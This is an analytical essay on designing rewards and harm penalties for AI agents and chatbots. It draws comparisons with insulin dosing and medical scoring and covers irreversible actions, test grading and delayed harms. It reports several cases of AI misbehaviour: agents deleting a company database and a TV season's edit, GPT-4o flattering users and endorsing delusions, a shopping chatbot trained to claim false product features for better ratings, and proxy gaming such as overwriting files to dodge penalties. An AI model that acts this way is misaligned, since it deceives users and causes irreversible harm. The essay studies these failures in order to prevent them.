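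If doing nothing causes harm D, instead of scoring zero, the threshold for acting falls to (L − D) / (L + G). With L = 99, G = 1 and D = 50, the agent should act when its chance of success is above 49%. Medicine has many such cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, while following the AI's advice risked it in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so an agent penalized only for wrong actions could reduce its penalties by giving less advice and leave patients worse off.

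### Tests that reward guessing

The same rule applies to answering questions. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both zero, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading is why models still invent facts after training that should have stopped them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

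"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer lose t / (1 − t) points. With G = 1, the threshold formula then gives t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer the same 60 correctly. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary grading, the guesser scores 70 and the cautious model scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesser's 30 mistakes reduce its score to 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious model still scores 60.

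Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question so that one model can do well at every setting. If the penalty is secret, a developer has to guess it and tune the model to that guess. They accept that a penalty should ideally match the real harm of a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. Within one test, a wrong birthday is therefore penalized as heavily as a wrong insulin dose. Error grids correct this fault in the scoring of glucose meters.

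The threshold also needs a reliable estimate of p, and a model's wording doesn't supply one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5). The models hedged without being asked to, and a model that has to state a probability may do better. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that signals inside a model help predict whether its answer is right.

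Some questions in the same study left out a detail that the answer depended on. Of 471 attempted answers to them, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the missing detail. An agent told to "delete the old database" on a server with two databases that fit the description needs to state which one it assumes is meant or point out that the instruction is ambiguous.

High thresholds are also hard to check. If an agent succeeds 300 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Confirming the 99.93% threshold in the table would take about 4,500 successes in a row.

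### Why a rare disaster is hard to learn from

A designer might hope to skip these estimates and let the agent learn caution from a large penalty. Suppose a risky shortcut causes a disaster once in 10,000 trials, and the penalty is 10,000 points. The average penalty is 1 point per trial. The standard deviation is:

√(0.0001 × 0.9999) × 10,000 ≈ 100

The noise is a hundred times as large as the quantity the agent has to learn. To estimate the average to within about 0.1, the agent needs (100 / 0.1)², or a million, trials.

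With less data, the agent often misjudges the shortcut. If the shortcut also saves 0.5 points each time, its true value is −0.5, so the agent should avoid it. But there is a 37% chance that 10,000 trials will include no disaster, and the shortcut then looks like a gain of 0.5. Fox and colleagues had this problem with insulin, when their first 12 simulated years of testing didn't reveal any of the fatal failures. Some training programs also cap extreme rewards to keep learning stable. A cap of 10 points would cut the average penalty here from 1 to 0.001.

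One remedy is to penalise something that comes before the disaster and happens more often. Suppose the agent deletes data without a backup once in 100 trials, and one in 100 of those deletions destroys something that matters. A penalty of 100 points for every unprotected deletion still averages 1 point per trial, but the standard deviation falls to about 10, so the agent needs only a hundredth of the data. Insulin controllers already learn this way, because the Magni risk penalises every low reading, not only the rare fatal one.

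The price is another proxy. An agent that loses points for deleting files might overwrite them with blanks.

### Penalties for closing off options

Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for a penalty that would cover damage nobody had thought to list. In relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, the agent loses points for making situations unreachable. The calculation compares the current state of the world with a baseline, the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing:

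penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

The reachability R of a state s is 1 if s is easy to reach, less if it takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible to reach. For example, a world with a robot in the left or right room and a vase that is intact or broken has four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact but only two once it breaks the vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, ignoring the number of steps. The baseline matters because the world also changes without the robot's help. If the robot lost points for every state that became unreachable, whatever the cause, it would have a reason to stop people from eating their lunch.

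In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty took a longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently.

Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals. For each goal, it estimates how well the agent could do after taking an action and after doing nothing, and penalises the difference. An action is therefore penalised for greatly increasing what the agent could do, as well as for reducing it. In SafeLife, a computer game for studying side effects, a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many of them.

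Nobody can list every state of a company's servers, and estimating every goal that a deletion might frustrate is almost as hard. Equal weights are also a problem, because deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer records each make some states unreachable, and strictly speaking so does every line that a program adds to a permanent log. The designer still has to choose exchange rates by deciding which losses matter and by how much.

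### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

An agent can also learn which actions are reversible by trial and error. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot controller together with a second one that learned to return the robot to its starting point. If the second controller's estimated chance of doing so fell too low, it took over before the robot went further. This method suits a simulated robot but not a live database, where the agent would have to delete something to learn that the deletion is permanent.

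Work on language-model agents mostly classifies actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers an agent whose instructions change partway through a task, which makes some of its earlier steps wrong. It sorts steps into four classes, and how much it takes to correct a step depends on its class.

| Class of action | Cost of putting it right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | None | Reading a file |
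| Exactly undoable | Usually small | Deleting data with a 48-hour delay |
| Compensable | Unavoidable once the agent has acted | Deleting a finished edit but not the footage |
| Beyond compensation | No remedy exists | Sending tokens to a stranger who keeps them |

The deleted edit is also a real case. In October 2026 an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of the Swedish edition of the TV competition *The Challenge* weeks before its release. The backup system also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

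*Revisable by Design* also gives a lower bound on how many of a task's steps an agent can't freely undo. If an agent can freely undo 95% of a task's steps, a run of 200 steps will include at least ten, on average, that it can't. Only better tools, such as a programming interface with an undo command, can lower this number, however clever the agent is.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes. The PocketOS case shows how hard it is to do this from the command alone. The same deletion could be undone when made on Railway's website but took effect immediately through the programming interface, so its class depended on Railway's settings, which don't appear in the command. Railway changed those settings within the week, so a correct list of dangerous commands would soon have been out of date.

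### Asking first and keeping a copy

An agent can also ask a person before deciding whether to act. Suppose a good action earns a reward of 1, a bad one loses 99, asking subtracts 0.05 for the person's time, and the person always spots a bad action. Asking is then better than refusing if the chance of success is above 5%, and better than acting without asking if it is below 99.95%.

This result depends heavily on how carefully the person reviews requests. If they approve one bad action in ten, asking beats refusing only when the action is more than 91% likely to be right, because each approved mistake carries a penalty of 99. If they approve half of the bad actions, the threshold rises to 98%. Someone who gets forty requests a day will probably start approving them unread, so an agent should save its questions for steps in the two high-penalty classes.

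A backup reduces L instead. If restoring the data costs 1 instead of 99, the threshold drops from 99% to 50%, which lets the agent do its job. But backups sometimes fail, as the television producers found. If one in twenty fails, the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9, and the threshold is about 86%. The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. The command that deleted the PocketOS database also seemed to delete its backups, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

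Railway's other measures limit what an agent can access. Its newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens that only work for projects the user selects, while the token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account. None of these safeguards requires the agent to learn anything, so they avoid the rare-penalty problem. But the 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in that time, so it doesn't protect against harm that takes a month to show.

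### Scoring harm separately from helpfulness

To train a model to avoid mistakes in what it writes, as opposed to what it does, developers need a measure of harm. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. Safe RLHF, published by researchers at Peking University in 2023, uses separate scores for helpfulness and harm, learned by asking people which of two answers was more helpful and, as a separate question, which was less harmful. Training then raised the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a limit, as the constrained insulin controllers do. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies to the team's test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

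That is a large improvement, but this limit applies to an average, like the one on the insulin controllers, so it can hide a rare catastrophe. People's choices between two answers also show which one is worse, but not by how much.

Tests of medical AI try to measure how much worse some errors are than others. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians rate 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9, with three physicians on each case. A 9 means leaving out the action could do severe harm, a 1 means taking it could, and 4 to 6 means the physicians see no clear answer. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe, and otherwise it drops a level. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

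Wu and colleagues, rather than the physicians, chose those weights, and they didn't base them on patient data. They tried many combinations and took the lowest weights at which a small change hardly altered the ranking of the AI systems. This is a good way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't test whether one severe harm is as bad as three moderate ones.

The difference would matter if someone used the score as a reward. Changing the weights can have little effect on a ranking because the systems that make many severe errors also make many moderate ones. Training could break that link by teaching a model to accept a few more severe errors in exchange for many fewer moderate ones, and the 24 to 8 ratio would then determine whether the trade improved the score. The insulin agent that learned from cost broke a similar link between cost and health.

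Other tests avoid the ratio. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fails any answer about lung cancer that contains a critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not have, however good the rest is. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades each kind of risky statement from 0 to 5 and scores the whole answer by its worst grade. These methods can rank answers differently. With the NOHARM weights, an answer with one severe error totals 24 and an answer with four moderate errors totals 32, so the second is worse. Under the worst-grade rule the first is worse, and a strict limit on severe errors fails only the first.

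A few errors can decide whether a model meets a strict limit. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's rate of critical errors rose from 3.3% on the easiest questions to 25% on the hardest. But the hardest level had only seven questions, with about 16 listed critical errors, so 25% is about four errors. An AI agent wrote the lists of critical errors from treatment guidelines, because Chen and colleagues consider rubrics written by people, like those of OpenAI's HealthBench, subjective and hard to scale. Physicians gave each HealthBench criterion between −10 and +10 points, so its exchange rates between criteria at least come directly from medical opinion.

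Physicians' ratings are slow to collect. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) instead uses a jury of language models, whose rubrics are principles about several kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm. Such a jury can score far more answers, but, as with the GRI's 330 clinicians, agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right.

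Any such score also has to count the harm an agent does by leaving things out. *IatroBench* (2026) measured this harm separately from the harm in what models wrote. All six models did some harm by omission, with averages from 0.79 to 2.28, while four averaged below 0.5 for harm in what they wrote. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for what it wrote and 1.13 for what it left out. The exact figures call for caution because Anthropic's Opus did the scoring and also had the lowest omission harm.

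### Where the comparison with glucose breaks down

Diabetes specialists could argue about weights because they agreed on what to measure. Every glucose reading falls on one scale, everyone knows that 20 mg/dL can kill, and trials such as the DCCT followed patients for years to see what happened to them. Agents' actions have no common scale. Two identical delete commands can remove a test file or a company's records, so the harm depends on what the command deletes and can't be measured from the command alone.

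The outcome data are also much worse than in diabetes. The DCCT counted severe lows in both groups, so a doctor could weigh the extra ones against the benefit. The three agent incidents became known because they were dramatic, and none of the accounts includes how many deletions or payments the same agents had made without trouble. We can estimate L for one company from such reports, but not the chance of failure needed for the threshold. Logs of every destructive command, including the harmless ones, would let us estimate that chance.

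Nobody can take back an insulin dose, but software engineers can sometimes make an agent's actions reversible, as Railway did in a week. Where they can, that is usually better than trying to set the right penalty for a permanent mistake. They can also test an agent on a copy of a database, 10,000 times if necessary, to see what it destroys, which no ethics committee would allow with insulin. They have no such copy for money sent to a stranger, so the designer still has to choose L for payments, messages and anything else that leaves the company's own machines.

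## Rewards when an AI's harm shows up late

A company soon notices if an AI deletes its database, but some harm from AI builds up unseen. A chatbot that flatters, a tutor that hands over the answers or an assistant that writes tangled code may do no visible harm in any one exchange, just as a single rise in blood glucose to 250 mg/dL does no measurable harm to the retina. Diabetes researchers could eventually count damaged eyes, but AI developers rarely have an equivalent count, and they replace their models every few months.

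### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI found that the replies flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

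OpenAI gives no figures for the weights, but a made-up case shows how such a shift works. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the scores are reversed. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings exceed 25% of the total, even though neither signal has changed.

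Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users. The results were good, but they were based partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal that had helped distort the model's training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and released the update because users liked it. The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

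In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. Both later changes seem sensible, but the promise about satisfaction is weaker because a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

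OpenAI found the flattery quickly because anyone could see it in the replies. Its account includes no estimate of the later harm, such as how many people quarrelled with a friend or made a bad decision as a result.

### Slow harms that researchers have measured

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight messages. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. People who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a reward based on their ratings would have strengthened the sycophancy. The study measured intentions right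 after the conversation, which can fade.

Evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran in 2025 with 981 people, those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

Lost skill is easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This was a before-and-after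 comparison, so a change in the doctors' workload or their patients could explain some of the drop.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. A score based on completed tasks would have been about the same for both groups.

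The evidence on code is mixed. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply and then fell back, while the code stayed roughly 40% more complex. But in an experiment with 151 developers, Markus Borg and colleagues found that people who later extended a program took about as long whether or not AI had helped write it. The program was small, and complex code may become a problem only in large ones.

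### Rating advice after its consequences

One way to account for late harm is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that people who rate advice on the spot are rating their forecast of how it will turn out, which the adviser can influence. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks.

Their method has a simulated shopper talk to the chatbot and choose a product, then uses a second language model to predict the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. The evaluator, also a language model during training, judges which of two conversations was better only after the outcome has been predicted. The model that predicts the outcome does not receive the chatbot's sales talk, so persuasion no longer raises the chatbot's reward.

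Liang and colleagues measured each shopper's true utility. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails the stated requirement scores −1. A shopper who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product was suitable scores 0.8. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, but both rose when they trained it on hindsight ratings.

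They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. They gave each participant a requirement and hid the products' features, so participants had to ask the chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
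|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have seen no real difference and might have released the first. The gap in outcomes is large, but although the study had 200 participants, it used only ten shopping scenarios with replies prepared in advance, so it covers a narrow range of conversations.

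The method works here because the simulation has the facts it needs. A list of features settles whether a television meets a requirement, and a buyer's disappointment directly follows the purchase. Nobody has a comparable list for what a year of flattery does to a marriage. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than feared because the chatbot can't manipulate the simulator into making them. But training can still favour behaviour whose harms the simulator leaves out, as the insulin simulator leaves out damage to the retina.

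### What an HbA1c for AI would need

A surrogate marker would avoid the need to simulate years ahead. HbA1c was usable as one because the glucose it reflects damages the eyes and kidneys, and because treatment that lowered it in the DCCT prevented complications. Even so, doctors who relied on it misjudged rosiglitazone and the intensive treatment in ACCORD.

No early marker of slow harm from AI appears to have passed a test like the DCCT. Thumbs ratings have failed a much easier test. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people's immediate ratings were not significantly related to true utility for the chatbot trained on such ratings (p = 0.47), but were for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005). So a marker can be informative about one model and useless for another, depending on what the developer trained the model to maximise.

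The best marker in the evidence above comes from medicine. In an American study of about 315,000 colonoscopies, each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate went with a 3% lower risk that the patient would later develop bowel cancer that the examination should have prevented. If that relation is causal, a fall of six points would raise the risk by about 20%. The other studies don't allow even a rough estimate like this, because nobody knows how a quiz score after one lesson relates to a programmer's ability five years later.

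A trial for an AI marker could randomly assign willing users to a more or a less flattering version of a chatbot for a year, then count a late outcome such as broken friendships. If the outcome affected 5% of one group and 4% of the other, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Finding participants would be easy, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its update. The difficulty is that the company would probably have replaced both versions before the results came in. The results would still be useful if they showed that an hour-long test, such as counting flattering replies, predicts what happens after a year.

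### Small doses and running totals

Even with a good marker, a designer has to decide when to apply the score. Flattery may resemble a toxin that is harmless in one day's dose but does damage if the dose is repeated daily for a month. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three workers and three jobs that expose them to a toxin. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and at around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker absorbs 17.5 units a day on the most dangerous job, which is safe by the daily measure but adds up to 525 over 30 days.

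An agent scored on each day separately kept the workers in the jobs that suited their skills. An agent scored on each month's total rotated them, which kept each worker's total near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. When Mertens and colleagues multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores, the agent protected two workers by mostly giving the worst job to the third, the least skilled, who absorbs 56 units a day in that job.

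They conclude that no established method handles harms on several timescales at once, and that this company needs more staff or better protection. Their combined method was an improvised search, so a better schedule may exist. Still, the example shows why scoring a chatbot one reply at a time can miss a harm that depends on the total across replies.

### Two harms with different discount rates

Delay creates a separate problem when a designer wants a discount factor close to 1 for distant harms and a lower one for harms that matter mainly now.

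Suppose a tutoring program predicts that a student will get stuck 20 steps from now. It can let the student struggle or give the answer. Struggling annoys the student, which carries a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Giving the answer reduces learning, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the discounted size of each penalty as the moment approaches.

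| Steps away | Annoyance | Lost learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Twenty steps before the moment, lost learning looks more than three times as bad as the student's struggle, so the program plans to let the student struggle. Seven steps before, the struggle looks worse, and when the time comes the program gives the answer. If it recalculates at every step, it will abandon its plan this way every time.

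Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a similar example about work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, but the best plan is to play for one day and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. The calculation gives the same answer every day, so the agent ends up playing forever. That is worth 1.00, the least of the plans that Pitis compares.

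He proves that no step-by-step reward can avoid this in general. The proof assumes that preferences are coherent under uncertainty, that today's plan for tomorrow matches what the agent will want tomorrow, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every one of its objectives is. The third assumption, with the first, makes the total value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If V′ is a value one step later, each objective follows its own rule:

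Vᵢ = rᵢ + γᵢ × Vᵢ′

The total must also follow a single rule, with one reward r and one factor γ:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = r + γ × (w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

Both can hold for every possible plan only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, so γ₁ and γ₂ have to be equal.

To avoid this, Pitis proposes letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own factor, so it must remember one extra number per objective. After 20 steps, the tutor's weights are 0.12 for annoyance and 0.82 for learning. The two costs then count as 0.12 and 0.41, as they did at the start, so the program keeps to its plan.

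*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding such plans, provided the discount factors are not too close together. In the paper's example, two owners each earn $3 million a year from a hotel. They can pay $1 million each to expand it and earn $6 million each from then on. The patient owner (discount factor 2/3) would expand at once, while the other (1/3) never would. The plan with the highest combined value is to wait two years and then expand. To follow it, the agent only has to count the years.

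History-dependent weights can eventually make a controller almost ignore one of the harms. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the weight of the faster-discounted harm shrinks by about a tenth relative to the other at every step, and after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times smaller. If that harm were a seizure, an insulin controller that had been running for nine hours would hardly try to prevent one. Pitis recognises that the preferences at the first moment would govern all later decisions, and suggests resetting the weights at intervals or letting old ones fade, though someone must then choose how quickly.

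A simpler solution is to use one discount factor for everything and penalize slow harm before it appears, as insulin controllers do with high glucose readings. This avoids the contradiction, but the designer needs a marker like HbA1c to know how much later damage to penalize.

### Whether one number can be enough

In 2021 David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities, and that a single number can represent several objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number can't represent some goals. They pointed out that animals need to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days, and that separate systems in the body handle pain and hunger.

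Their mathematical objection is about weighted sums. Suppose one treatment has a fast harm of 0 and a slow harm of 10, a second has 10 and 0, and a third has 6 and 6. If the weights add up to 1, the third treatment always scores 6, and the better of the other two scores at most 5. Since lower scores are better, a weighted sum never picks the third treatment, although many patients would. This is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against single numbers, because the sum of the squared harms is also a single number, and it picks the third treatment, which scores 72 while the others score 100.

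*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions that determine exactly when a single step-by-step reward can express a goal. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how a delay changes preferences. A goal that meets only the first four can still have a single reward, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. This fits the result on discount rates, where one number also becomes possible once it can depend on history.

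Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits can break two of the first four conditions for rational choice. Suppose a doctor wants the most time in range but requires average time below 70 mg/dL to stay under 4%. Treatment A gives 85% in range with 5% low, and treatment B gives 70% with 2% low, so the doctor picks B. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the patient gets the chosen treatment or treatment C, which gives 60% in range with 1% low. Choosing A now averages 72.5% in range and 3% low, and choosing B averages 65% and 1.5%. Both meet the limit, so the doctor picks A. One of the conditions rules out this reversal, so anyone who wants such a limit has to give up that condition or apply the limit to each patient's actual lows instead of the average.

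*Reward is enough* makes a claim about how intelligence could arise, while much of the reply concerns how people should specify what they want, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. For someone designing a reward today, the practical argument for separate scores is stronger than the mathematical one. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when the weights change, while an agent trained on a single total has no record of the parts. This is particularly useful for slow harms, because the designer has to choose a weight long before there is evidence of how much they matter.
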